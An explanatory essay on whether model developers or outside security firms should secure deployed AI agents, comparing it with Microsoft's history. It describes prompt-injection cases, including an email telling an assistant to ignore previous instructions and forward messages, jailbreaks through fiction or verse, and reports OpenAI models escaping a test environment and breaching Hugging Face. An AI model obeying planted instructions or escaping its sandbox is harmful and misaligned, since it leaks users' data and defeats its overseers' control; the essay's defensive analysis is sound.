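# Who should secure deployed AI systems: model developers or specialist security firms?

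## What does it mean to secure a deployed AI system, and who does the work?

An AI system is deployed once people rely on it for real work outside the lab that trained it. Securing it means preventing attackers from making it leak its users' information or do things they never asked for. This became more urgent as companies moved from chatbots, which only produce text, to agents, which can also use tools to send email, edit files and run code. An attack that would make a chatbot write a bad paragraph could make an agent send a company's payroll to a stranger.

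Several organisations are involved in any agent working inside a company. More than one of them could plausibly take charge of protecting it, and they disagree about which should.

### The assistant and the people around it

Suppose a company of two hundred people gives its staff an assistant that reads their email and opens files on the shared drive. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trained the model inside the assistant, and typically runs it on its own machines and charges for access. The company is the deployer because it built the model into something its staff can use and decided which mailboxes and folders the assistant can reach. The employee who types a request is the user. The company may also hire a specialist security firm, which tests, filters, monitors or restricts systems that others built. F5, an American networking company, has moved into this business.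 *F5 CEO On Massive AI Security Opportunity* (Alspach, 2026) describes the platform F5 launched in June 2026, which shows a company what AI its staff are using, runs test attacks on models and puts custom filters around them.

The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, also counts outsiders among the parties. They are everyone whose web pages were used to train the model and everyone whose documents or messages the system later takes in. He describes all the parties as "mutually suspicious". In the example, the outsiders include anybody who knows an employee's email address.

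When the employee asks for a summary of the night's email, the request goes first to ordinary software that Rescorla calls the agent wrapper. The wrapper passes the request to the model, along with a list of the available tools and a description of each. The model returns structured text that names a tool, in this case the one that opens the inbox. The wrapper recognises the format, opens the inbox and sends the contents back to the model, without notifying the employee. This exchange repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. The model only produces text, and other software acts on it, so somebody can add a check between the two steps.

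The arrangement changes if the company picks an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. The company can then run the model on its own machines. The developer no longer sees the traffic or filters it as it would for a hosted version, so the company has to install any filters itself. Rescorla notes that as of July 2026 all of the most capable models were closed, so the hosted arrangement is the more relevant one.

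### Where a defence can go

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from a developer that also sells agents, names four components of an agent where security can be applied. The model is the trained network. The harness is the set of instructions and limits the model works under, such as a rule never to send mail without confirmation. The tools are the services the model can call, such as mail and file programs. The environment is where the agent runs and what it can reach from there. An assistant on a laptop inside the company network can reach different data, with different stakes, than the same assistant on a personal phone.

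In Anthropic's example of an attack on this kind of assistant, an email in the employee's inbox contains a line telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads so that the model follows them instead of its user's. The employee has done nothing wrong and may never see the line, because the attacker can write it in an invisible font. People have already tried this outside the laboratory. Rescorla cites a 2025 finding of hidden prompts in 18 papers on a preprint site, including a demand for only a positive review, though he adds that nobody knows how well these prompts worked.

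Each component offers a chance to stop the forwarded mail:

- The developer can train the model to recognise a planted command.
- The harness can demand the employee's approval before any message leaves the company.
- The company can leave the sending tool out altogether, so that the assistant drafts and a person sends.
- The environment can confine the assistant to a single mailbox.

None of these measures is foolproof, and some make the system less useful. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out approval requests when a task needs dozens. Permissions also tend to start too broad. Rob Sanders of Okta, which sells identity-management software, said at a roundtable hosted by Techzine that an employee's full write access to a sales database is no reason to give the employee's agent the same. In *The key to agentic security*, Vincent goes further, arguing that the danger lies mainly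 in what an agent can reach and do, and that the model is only part of it. He is chief technology officer of a vendor in this field, and his view suits a firm with no access to the inside of anyone's model. Anthropic's advice that customers choose tools, data and permissions carefully also suits Anthropic, because it moves some of the burden off the developer, though he and Anthropic may both be right about the engineering.

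A prompt injection targets the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the target is the developer's policy. The user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, an employee might obtain a phishing email by asking for a novel in which a persuasive character writes one. Rescorla reproduces a similar sequence of prompts, and mentions researchers who got past the refusals of a variety of models by putting the request into verse.

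A guardrail is a filter outside the model that inspects inputs or outputs and can block them. The filter may run on AI, but it is separate from the model it guards, so a firm with no access to that model's internals can sell one. The industry also uses the word loosely for almost any limit on a system. Red teaming is an authorized attack on a system to find its weaknesses. For example, before staff start using the assistant, a tester sends it a few hundred poisoned emails and records which ones worked.

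Huxiu's *管住AI，成了一门新生意* (roughly, "Keeping AI in check has become a new business", 2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, lists these jobs in the order a company would meet them. Testing comes before launch, followed by screening what passes in and out, restricting what the agent may open or change, and monitoring what it does. If the assistant does forward the ten messages, somebody needs a record of which data it read and which tools it called, and preferably an alert early enough to stop it.

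### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection superficially resembles SQL injection, an older problem that software engineers have largely solved. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it with commands written in SQL. If a careless programmer pastes a visitor's form entry straight into an SQL command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL where a name should go. The database then runs that fragment and may return every record it holds. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data even if it looks like a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and that websites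 now rarely suffer from it.

A language model has no such blank. The wrapper joins the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the emails into one sequence, and the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give priority to the instruction part. But the model processes the markers as part of the same sequence, and the training reduces the chance that it will follow a planted command but does not eliminate it. In David C's view, all these methods impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that does not have one.

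He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He prefers to compare it to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into using them on his behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable. He therefore recommends assuming that attacks will sometimes succeed, working out the worst an attacker could do with the assistant's tools, and limiting that damage with fixed rules in ordinary software. One such rule is that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more power over the company's files than the stranger has. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, a language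 model may be a bad choice for the job.

Rescorla agrees that nobody knows a robust defence. For the stronger claim, that one may be infeasible with current designs, he cites the National Cyber Security Centre, so the two sources are not fully independent on that point. He also sees limits to containing the damage. Tight permissions stop the assistant from forwarding ten messages, but they don't stop an email that only slants the summary, for example by getting the assistant to describe a supplier's invoice as already approved.

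Anthropic admits that its defences, even when combined, are no guarantee, and David C warns buyers about any outside product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### Two things people call AI security

People use the phrase "AI security" for both protecting the assistant and using AI to protect something else, which are different activities. In a preliminary draft of December 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, lists securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as overlapping but separate areas of work. A filter in front of the email assistant falls under securing AI, while a model that searches the company's payroll software for flaws falls under cyber defence, even if the same developer trained the model in the assistant.

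Public debate conflates using AI for cybersecurity with securing AI itself. Huxiu's article on the business of restraining AI quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on cybersecurity as a likely next big application for AI, then immediately cites a market forecast for "Securing AI". Huang was describing a use for AI, while the forecast covers what companies will spend on protecting it. A developer whose model is very good at finding holes in other people's software has not shown that the model will ignore an instruction planted in an email. Developers now sell security tools of their own, so buyers have some reason to judge the two claims separately.

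Some people also use the phrase for keeping thieves away from a closed model's weights, which is undisputedly the developer's job.

### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the planted email works and the attacker receives ten messages full of a client's personal data. Asking who was responsible could mean asking who should have trained the model better, written the approval rule or cut the permissions. It could also mean asking who should have checked that work, and whether the checker answered to the people who did it. Anthropic concedes that developers test their agents by their own methods and that nobody independent verifies the results. Fortune (2026) published a case for inspectors and auditors separate from the companies that build AI. That proposal is about checking, so a developer could accept it in full and still build all of its own defences.

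Securing a deployed system also means answering to the client, the press and the regulator when it fails. A company that hires out the security work still has this responsibility. "Delegating the Task Doesn't Delegate the Accountability" is the subtitle of an essay by Trent (2026), in *Don’t Anoint the Agents*. He is writing about AI agents that work for security teams, but the point also applies to a company that pays a firm to guard its assistant. Within the deploying company, there may be no one person who answers for a failure. SC Media's *What AI security means for enterprise security leaders* divides the work among governance staff, the team that manages logins and permissions, application-security engineers and the fraud desk. "Who am I going to keep accountable?" Pez Nikpour of the consultancy Slalom asked Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*.

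Someone also has to pay for the losses an agent causes. Bernard Montel of Tenable, which sells software for finding security weaknesses, argued in TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* that if the law held developers and deployers strictly liable (without proof of fault) for losses caused by an unconstrained agent, guardrails would soon become a core requirement. Strict liability would still require proof that the agent caused the loss. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a survey of 300 enterprise leaders in which only 26% felt very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The survey comes from Arkose Labs, which sells defences against bots and agents, and it measures confidence, which may be a poor guide to what the companies could prove.

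Two people can disagree about one of these and agree about another. An engineer at a model developer and a consultant at a security firm may disagree about who should filter the incoming mail but agree that the company owes its client the explanation. Two lawyers may agree that the developer should train its model against injection but disagree about who pays when the training fails.

### The dispute

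One side holds that the model developer should do most of the work. Prompt injections and jailbreaks exploit the way the model works, and only the developer of a closed model can retrain it. The developer also watches traffic from many customers at once and can correct a weakness for all of them, which a company of two hundred people cannot do for itself. Anthropic asks customers, standards bodies and governments to do their part, but writes that none of this replaces the work developers have to do. On this view, the developer has to make the system safe, and outside products add to that protection.

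The other side holds that developers are poor judges of their own products and that independent specialists should secure them. Snyk, which sells tools for checking code, said "The generator can't be the validator" in July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that organisations tolerate different amounts of risk, so nobody can necessarily expect developers to police themselves in the way every organisation wants. Liu Yan, who founded a Chinese AI-security start-up, told Huxiu that a developer's defences cover only that developer's models, while a company may use several. All three firms would gain business if specialists did the work.

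## Why might the team that builds a product be the wrong team to secure it?

Snyk's line about the generator and the validator restates an old bookkeeping rule called separation of duties. Under this rule, no one person or body should control every step of a sensitive process, so that a single failure isn't enough to let errors or abuse through. Accountants used it against dishonest clerks long before anyone applied it to software. We may not learn much from a rule for stopping theft about honest engineers who miss things.

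### A rule for catching thieves

A large business divides the handling of money among several people so that nobody can steal it alone. The Nakamoto Institute's *Patterns of Integrity* names three functions to keep apart: authorising a transaction, recording it and holding the assets. The warehouse, the sales desk and the cashier each report every transaction to a separate accounting department. If the warehouse ships ten crates and the cashier reports payment for eight, accounting sees the mismatch, so a thief would need a colleague in another department to lie as well.

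The idea reached computing in the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight design principles for protecting stored data, including "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. The tutorial's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of a nuclear weapon. This version is broader than the bookkeepers' rule because it covers accidents as well as theft.

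In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied separation of duties, a bookkeeping practice, to computer security. Military security mostly meant keeping secrets from people without clearance, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worried more about false or altered records. In their model, staff could change important data only through approved programs, and different people had to carry out the steps of a transaction. For example, one person orders the goods, another records their arrival, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. Someone who could do all four could pay a company that did not exist. That October, computing and audit bodies held a workshop in response to Clark and Wilson's paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

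One of Clark and Wilson's rules comes close to addressing this dispute. It bars anyone who may create or certify an approved program from running it on live data, which helps prevent programmers from using their own programs to steal. But it doesn't separate creating a program from certifying it, so it leaves open whether programmers may certify their own work.

Some firms found fixed divisions of duties too rigid. Nash and Poland, of the British company Gamma Secure Systems, examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It separated duties sensibly but still broke Clark and Wilson's rules. They also described "dynamic" separation, which depends on what each person has already done. A clerk might enter one payment and approve a colleague's, but never approve the one she entered. This kind of separation depends on who did a particular piece of work, not on job titles,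 so in principle an engineer at a model developer could check a model she did not help build.

US federal agencies now work from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that treats three related things separately:

- **Separation of duties** exists to prevent abuse of authorised access. For example, the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records.
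- **Independent assessment** means that the people who judge whether the defences work are impartial and do not assess their own work. They may come from inside or outside the organisation.
- **Authorisation** means that a senior official accepts the remaining risk and lets the system run. In federal agencies this must be a federal employee, so an agency cannot hire the job out.

Most complaints about model developers concern mistakes and weak motives rather than theft, so the control on independent assessment is a closer precedent than the control on separation of duties.

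### The argument in steps

Written out, the case against builders goes roughly like this:

1. People who build a system overlook some of its flaws, or leave them alone, for reasons that come from having built it.
2. People who did not build it, and do not answer to those who did, would catch some of those flaws.
3. An attacker may need only one of them.
4. So a system that only its builders have checked will probably go into use with dangerous flaws that others could have caught.
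5. So somebody other than the builders should secure it.

Premise 2 has to be tested against field evidence. Premise 1 rests on four claims about builders that people tend to conflate. We should separate them because they call for different remedies, some of which don't involve an outside firm.

### Builders share the assumptions that caused the flaw

Glenford Myers's *The Art of Software Testing*, a textbook first published in 1979, advises programmers to avoid testing their own programs. A programmer who has misunderstood the specification will probably carry the misunderstanding into the tests, and the program will pass them. Myers compares this to proofreading your own writing, where you may miss errors because you know what each sentence is supposed to say.

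Suppose the engineers who built the email assistant in the previous section picture a planted command as a line that orders the model to ignore its instructions. They collect thousands of these lines, train the model to resist them, and test it on a few hundred that they held back, where it does well. Then an attacker sends a polite note that appears to come from the IT department and asks for copies of recent messages to be sent to a backup address. Neither the training nor the test included anything similar, because both were based on the same engineers' idea of an attack.

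The remedy is a tester who took no part in the original thinking. A colleague on another team may be enough if she writes her attacks without looking at the training set. But colleagues can still share assumptions if they have read the same internal documents and learned from one another. Testers from an outside firm are more likely to think differently, though this isn't guaranteed.

NIST's catalogue defines independence in a control for filters that inspect data as it moves between networks with different security levels. Two filters count as independent if they use different code bases and supporting libraries, such as two vendors' software for reading the same image format. Because this definition concerns how the filters work, an outside firm's guardrail could be less independent than it looks if it runs on the developer's own model, or if the firm trained it on the same public list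 of attacks the developer used.

### Attacking is a different skill from building

Builders try to make a product work for people who use it as intended, while attackers look for uses that nobody intended. Myers thinks it is extremely hard to design a program and then look at it "with a destructive eye", and compares this to stripping wallpaper that you hung yourself. One of his examples is a program that classifies triangles by side length. Few people think to test it with 1, 2 and 5, which cannot form a triangle.

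Security flaws are harder for a product's builders to notice than other flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that normal use doesn't reveal errors that open an improper route into a system, because normal users don't try such routes. An assistant could summarise email well for a year before anyone learned that it also follows instructions in emails from strangers.

This claim is probably right, but it is the least useful for deciding who should employ the attackers, because a large developer can hire people with the skill. The case for an outside firm is mostly about cost. A deployer with two hundred staff cannot afford full-time attackers, so it hires some for two weeks. A firm that attacks dozens of products also learns techniques on one that work on another, though a large developer sees plenty of attacks too.

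*Myers' testing principles* (2015), a University of Auckland software lecture, raises the question of whether some tests should stay secret, since an unexpected test is no longer unexpected once the programmer has seen it. A developer that trains its model on every attack its testers report has this problem, because the model may learn those attacks and little else. The developer can reduce the problem in-house by keeping some of the testers' files from the people who train the model.

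### Teams neglect what their employer cannot measure

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied employees who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a team of engineers divides its effort between features, which the company can count, and security, which the company cannot observe until something goes wrong. A bonus for features gets more work on features. If the two tasks compete for the same time and attention, it also pulls effort away from security. In simplified notation, the best bonus is:

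b = (F − kS) / (1 + R)

Here b is the bonus for each unit of feature work. F is what a little more feature work is worth to the company, and S is what a little more security work is worth. The engineers give up k units of security work for each extra unit of feature work. R, which is never negative, grows with the noise in the measurements and with the engineers' dislike of uncertain pay.

Say that each extra hour on features costs half an hour of security, and that an hour of security is worth twice as much as an hour on features. Then kS equals F, and the best bonus is zero. The company should pay a flat salary even if it can count features perfectly. (The result assumes that engineers do some security work unprompted, out of pride or interest. If they would do none without a bonus, it fails.)

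Myers similarly argues that programming organisations find it difficult to be objective about their own programs, because proper testing threatens the delivery date and the budget. Companies largely judge project managers on date and cost, which are easy to measure, while reliability is extremely hard to quantify.

The remedies that follow from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model are changes within the company. It can tie pay less closely to measured performance, or it can divide the jobs so that one group does the easily measured work and another does the rest. An example of the second remedy would be a security team inside the developer, with its own budget and with pay that doesn't depend on launch dates.

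That only works if the company's leaders want security. If customers cannot tell a secure assistant from an insecure one, the market rewards the whole company for features, much as the bonus rewarded the engineers. Moving departments around won't change that incentive, but a regulator might, as might customers who insist on seeing outside test results.

Specialist security firms can have poor incentives too. A buyer can count the attacks that a guardrail blocked last month but not the ones it missed, so the firm has some reason to focus on raising the number blocked.

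### A body that certifies itself has a conflict of interest

Even if a developer were excellent at securing its products, with imaginative testers, skilled attackers and well-designed pay, its customers would still have little reason to take its word that its agent is safe. The developer gains from declaring the agent safe, and customers can't tell from the declaration whether it is true.

An in-house team helps least where impartiality matters. Under NIST's control, impartial assessors do not assess their own work, act as employees of the organisation they serve or put themselves in a position to advocate for it. This is hard to reconcile with NIST's permission to use assessors from inside the organisation, and NIST leaves the authorising official to decide how much independence a given system needs. An outside assessor's independence depends partly on whether the system's owners stay out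 of the contracting or cannot influence the result. A specialist's independence therefore looks doubtful if the developer chooses it, pays it and can drop it next year. It looks better if the deployer hires the specialist, because the deployer wants to know whether the system is secure.

In one variant of authorisation, at least one of the officials who approve the system comes from another organisation. NIST says this may be necessary when that organisation has a stake in the outcome. A stake therefore counts against an assessor but in favour of an approver, because their jobs differ. The assessor reports how well the defences work, while the approver decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The people who will suffer if things go wrong have a good claim to take part in that decision.

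Conflict of interest is the only one of the four claims that the developer cannot fully answer by reorganizing internally. Addressing it requires someone outside the developer with the power to say no, though that person need not build a filter or know how to build one. For the email assistant, the deployer fits this role because it can refuse to switch the assistant on and has to face the client if the messages leak.

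### Snyk's version

Snyk's *The Generator Can't Be the Validator* (2026), published a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the breach, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that OpenAI was "generator, examiner, and safety inspector" of its own model because it had designed the test, the isolation around it and the reduced safeguards. No outsider was in a position to catch the escape before the models reached another company's servers.

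Like Liu Yan, Snyk points out that a company may use several developers' models. Each developer has its own methods and timetable for disclosing problems, so their self-certifications don't give the company a single judgement. Snyk wants one independent layer that scores every model the same way. This is a good argument for a common standard, and it would hold even if every developer were honest and skilled.

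Snyk ran 300 security scans in which AI models repeatedly checked the same code with the same prompts. It compared them with static analysis, which checks code against fixed rules and gives the same answer each time. About 85% of the AI findings that matched known, verified vulnerabilities recurred in every run, but nearly half of the other findings appeared in only one run out of five. Snyk concludes that AI review is useful for finding possible flaws but cannot validate them by itself, because validation requires reproducibility.

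Unrepeatable findings don't show that a checker must be independent. The scans tested whether a model gives the same answer twice, and nothing in the comparison depended on who ran it. If an outside firm used the same AI reviewer, its findings would presumably vary between runs too. A developer that ran a fixed-rule scanner on its own code would get identical results every time, but it would still be the only judge of its own work.

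Repeatability can also mislead, because a scanner with a blind spot misses the same flaw on every run, and a finding that turns up once in five runs may be real. Snyk calls these findings unverified, so it is unclear how many were false alarms. A working exploit would confirm that a flaw is real, however rarely the model flagged it. The numbers do support a narrower rule, that anyone who uses an AI reviewer should run it several times and confirm its findings by other means. They also concern flaws in code, which is a different problem from whether an agent obeys instructions planted in an email.

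Snyk sells the checks it recommends. The same post promotes Evo, a platform that lists the models and agents a company is running, attacks them, scores the risk and can block actions that break the company's policy. It also advertises a continuous testing service, then in early access. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but if Snyk tests a system that its own controls protect, it is assessing its own work, and by its own principle someone else should validate Evo.

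### From checking to securing

In its more careful wording, Snyk says that the creator of an AI system cannot be the "sole authority" that certifies its safety, which matches step 4 of the argument. The slogan sounds more like step 5, which does not follow from step 4.

A firm that bars its bookkeeper from auditing the accounts still has the bookkeeper keep them. If the auditor took over the books, the firm would need a new auditor. Similarly, a specialist that takes over the defence of the assistant becomes the builder of that defence, with its own assumptions, deadlines and sales targets, so premises 1 to 4 apply to it too. "Builders should not be the only checkers" therefore leads to "builders should not do the securing" only if whoever checks a defence should also build it, and separation of duties rules out that combination.

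Myers makes an exception for debugging, the correction of known errors, which he says the original programmer does more efficiently. An outside tester might discover the trick with the backup address, but the developer of a closed model would have to do the retraining. Hugging Face divided the work similarly after the breach. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it replaced its credentials and tightened its controls, while outside forensic specialists helped investigate the breach and review its policies.

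Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle gives some support for having outsiders build defences. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer's training stops 90% of planted emails and a separate guardrail stops 90% of whatever reaches it. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, 1% of the emails get through. If both miss the same emails, 10% get through and the guardrail adds nothing. This supports adding a second defence, built by different people using a different method, but it gives no reason to remove the developer's.

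Saltzer and Schroeder gave another reason for letting customers bring their own protection. A mechanism that serves every user has to satisfy all of them, which is harder than satisfying one. Where designers have the choice, they should let a dissatisfied user substitute another mechanism. But their paper also recommends keeping protection mechanisms as small and simple as possible, and each extra product in front of the assistant adds software that somebody has to inspect.

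### The case for building security in

Many engineers would object that the whole discussion starts too late. W. Edwards Deming, an American authority on manufacturing quality, told companies to stop depending on mass inspection and to build quality into the product. In software, the similar principle of "secure by design" means that makers ship products that are safe without extra work by the customer. DevSecOps makes programmers, security staff and operations staff jointly responsible for security, usually with automatic checks whenever somebody changes the code. Microsoft's reforms of its development process follow the same approach. Evo partly follows it too, because it can run as one of those automatic checks.

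Myers also supplies arguments for this side. The earlier a team finds an error, the less it costs to correct and the more likely the correction is to be right. Once computer-based testing starts, programmers feel pressure to fix errors quickly and make more mistakes in the fixes. Changing an existing program also tends to produce more errors per statement than writing a new one. Group readings of code typically catch 30% to 70% of the logic and coding errors found by the end of testing, but they are poor at catching high-level design mistakes. Inspection at the end is therefore likely to find the smaller errors, when repairs are expensive and likely to go wrong.

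Prompt injection looks like a high-level design problem. Parameterised queries, which fixed SQL injection, were a design change, and David C's advice to cut an assistant's privileges is one too. If a company lets its assistant send mail to anyone and then hires a tester, it will probably get a long report on ways to misuse that power. The company could have prevented most of those misuses by leaving out the sending tool.

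Outsiders also know less about the design. The code inspections that Myers describes usually involve four people: a moderator who did not write the program, the programmer, the designer and a test specialist. The programmer explains the program to the others, statement by statement. Myers expects the programmer, rather than the rest of the team, to find many of the errors just by explaining the code aloud. This is a reason to involve the builders, although the method also depends on having other people there to listen.

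The University of Auckland lecture raises the question of how likely an objective and independent outsider is to know what the stakeholders want. This is a problem for the email assistant, because a tester who doesn't know which invoices the company has approved cannot tell an accurate summary from a slanted one. The model developer doesn't know which invoices are approved either, but the deployer does. Knowledge is a reason to have whoever designed a part of the system secure it, and the deployer often designed the permissions and approval rules.

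The remaining worry is that builders will take less care if someone else secures the product. The Register's *Rules of Thumb (sometimes) considered harmful* (2005) gives the hypothetical case of programmers who follow the rule against testing their own work and hand over programs that don't run properly. The testers find the silly errors efficiently but run out of time, so the complicated errors may get through. Similarly, a model developer that expected every customer to buy a guardrail might put less effort into training its model to resist prompt injection.

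That is plausible, but The Register offers a thought experiment rather than data, and the effect could be the opposite. A team that expects a hostile tester next week may take more care, especially if a bad result would delay the launch. The effect probably depends largely on whether failing the test has consequences for the builders.

Customers also cannot see whether a developer has built security in. Deming objected to depending on inspection, so his argument allows some inspection. The Register suggests that programmers do the basic testing of each unit themselves so that the quality team can concentrate on the rest. For the assistant, the developer would try the obvious poisoned emails before release, so the outside testers would not spend their fortnight rediscovering them.

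## How did enterprise software divide security between makers and specialists?

Microsoft Windows is a long-running test of who should secure a product. For more than twenty-five years, Microsoft has written the operating system on most office computers, while other companies have sold security products for it. Each side has failed badly at least once, and they have argued in public about which of them customers should trust.

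### Worms, antivirus and a memo

Around the turn of the century, several worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread through Windows machines. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) cites three attacks, "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda, as the background to the company's change of direction. Windows had little built-in protection at the time. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft quietly reveals whether you need a third-party antivirus software* (2026), few people took its defences seriously even in the Windows 7 years, so the usual advice was to install Norton, McAfee or Kaspersky.

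Antivirus products mostly compared files with a list of signatures, or fingerprints of malicious programs the antivirus firm had already seen. A signature could stop a known worm, but the flaw the worm used remained until Microsoft fixed it. Nobody planned this division of labour, in which Microsoft wrote the software and the fixes while other firms protected customers until the fixes arrived.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told all staff by email that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority, and that they should choose fixing security problems over adding features if they could not do both. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo with a sceptical introduction. Gates had cited a change to the Outlook mail program as good work, and the site replied that Microsoft had made this simple change only after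 years of public humiliation. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) argued that Microsoft would have to earn trust and that customers should judge it by its results.

The change of priorities slowed Microsoft's product development. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)* cites a New York Times report that 7,000 programmers would stop development for a month of security training. Swoyer's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) reports that work on Windows Server 2003 nearly stopped during the training. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security manager, later told Network World that security problems had delayed products such as Server 2003 by nine months. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the employer, Microsoft, had stopped rewarding features alone.

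The worms continued in 2003 with SQL Slammer and Blaster. In *Security Engineering in Windows Vista*, Lambert (2006) lists both, along with Code Red and Nimda, among the attacks he lived through as a Microsoft employee. By 2006 he was managing an in-house team of hackers.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

In July 2004 Microsoft turned its emergency measures into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe it from the inside, as two of the people who ran it. Microsoft was making it compulsory for any software that would handle personal data, run inside an organisation or connect to a network. Games for very young children were exempt. Everyone else had work to do at each stage:

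- While planning, the product team got an adviser from a central security team, who stayed with the product until release. Staff called this person the "security buddy".
- During design, the team listed the ways into the program and switched off by default whatever most users would not need. It also went through the program component by component, working out what an attacker might want and how to stop him. This is called threat modelling.
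- During coding, engineers scanned the code with automatic tools, read one another's work, and fed the program malformed input to see whether it broke (fuzz testing).
- Before release, the team held a "security push" of extra reviews and tests, and the central security team carried out a Final Security Review.
- After release, the company investigated reported flaws and looked for similar mistakes elsewhere.

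The Final Security Review separated duties inside one company, since the people who wrote the product did not review it. The reviewers could hire outside contractors to help, but Lipner and Howard preferred an in-house team because it had to talk to the programmers often and be trusted with sensitive technical and business information. The product team remained responsible for fixing the flaws, and the advisers helped it solve its problems without doing the work for it.

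Lipner and Howard opposed leaving security to testers at the end, writing that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security". In their view, if testers found many flaws in the final review, the team had done the earlier stages badly and should return to them. This is close to Deming's view of inspection, although Microsoft kept the final review.

Microsoft also tried to address the difficulty of measuring security. Its managers planned to track indirect measures, such as how many engineers had taken the training and how many flaws people found after release. Executives would see the totals regularly, so a product team that neglected security would at least have poor figures.

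### Who counted the flaws

By Microsoft's figures, the process worked. Microsoft counted 40 security bulletins (public notices of a flaw and its fix) rated "critical" or "important" in the first 320 days of Windows 2000 Server, and 9 in the same period for Windows Server 2003. In an interview that Microsoft published, Howard said critical or important vulnerabilities fell 63% over the first year. eWeek reported Lipner's comparison of 62 bulletins with 24. Microsoft later wrote that Windows Vista was on track to have about half as many vulnerabilities as its predecessor, Windows XP Service Pack 2, despite containing more code.

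Microsoft chose all of these comparisons and did the counting. The first shows a fall of 78% and Lipner's shows a fall of 61%, so the size of the improvement depends on what you count and for how long. A bulletin can cover several flaws, and a flaw that nobody has reported isn't counted. Microsoft also had no formal severity scale when Windows 2000 came out, so it rated those bulletins years later. Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but said it was too early for conclusive claims.

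There is less evidence from outsiders, but it agrees with Microsoft's. The most convincing comes from Symantec, the maker of Norton, a competitor with a commercial reason to portray Windows as unsafe. *Assessment of Windows Vista Kernel-Mode Security*, by Symantec researcher Matthew Conover, found a "dramatic reduction" in the attack surface (the parts an attacker can reach) of the system's core, but also weaknesses that malware might still use. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* cites fuzz tests by Dan Kaminsky, an outside security researcher, that showed a significant reduction in flaws. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) credited Microsoft with reducing vulnerabilities in its operating systems and helping to change how others develop software.

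The builder probably got much better at securing its own product, mostly with its own staff. It improved only after worms and angry customers had made poor security a commercial problem.

### The fight over the kernel

The kernel, the lowest layer of an operating system, manages memory and starts programs. Some security firms had learned to alter the Windows kernel while it was running, a practice called kernel patching. When a program asked Windows to start another program, the security firm's code received the request first and could refuse it. In CRN's *McAfee Slams Microsoft Over Vista Security*, John Viega of McAfee said his company used its access to the kernel to protect its customers. This access allowed products to recognise malware by its behaviour, without waiting for a signature.

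Criminals patched the kernel too, because malware that controls the kernel can hide from all the software running above it. Microsoft responded with Kernel Patch Protection, also known as PatchGuard, which shuts the computer down if it finds that anything has modified the kernel's code or certain important data. Microsoft applied it only to 64-bit versions of Windows, which had included it since May 2005 (Cherry, 2007, *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published*). Few people complained at first because few ran those versions. The public dispute began in 2006, as Vista approached release.

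George Samenuk, the head of McAfee, objected in an open letter, reproduced in Softpedia's *Dear computer users around the world* (2006), that firms like his had "none of the conflicts of interest" that come from owning the operating system. He warned that if everyone relied on Microsoft's approach alone, its failure would affect 97% of the world's desktops. Symantec was willing to accept a locked kernel if it had access itself. Sarah Hicks, a Symantec vice president, told Hines (2006), in *Security Vendors Reject Microsofts Call for Innovation*, that Microsoft should open the kernel "in a certified way" to security firms. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Caves on Vista Security*, Symantec had been requesting access for well over a year.

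Scott Field, who worked on kernel security at Microsoft, gave the company's technical reply in *An Introduction to Kernel Patch Protection*. He said Microsoft could not reliably distinguish "known good" software from malicious software. Even if it could, a malware author could bundle a trusted product with his own code to get past the check. Field added that Microsoft's own security products had to obey the same rule, which Viega did not believe.

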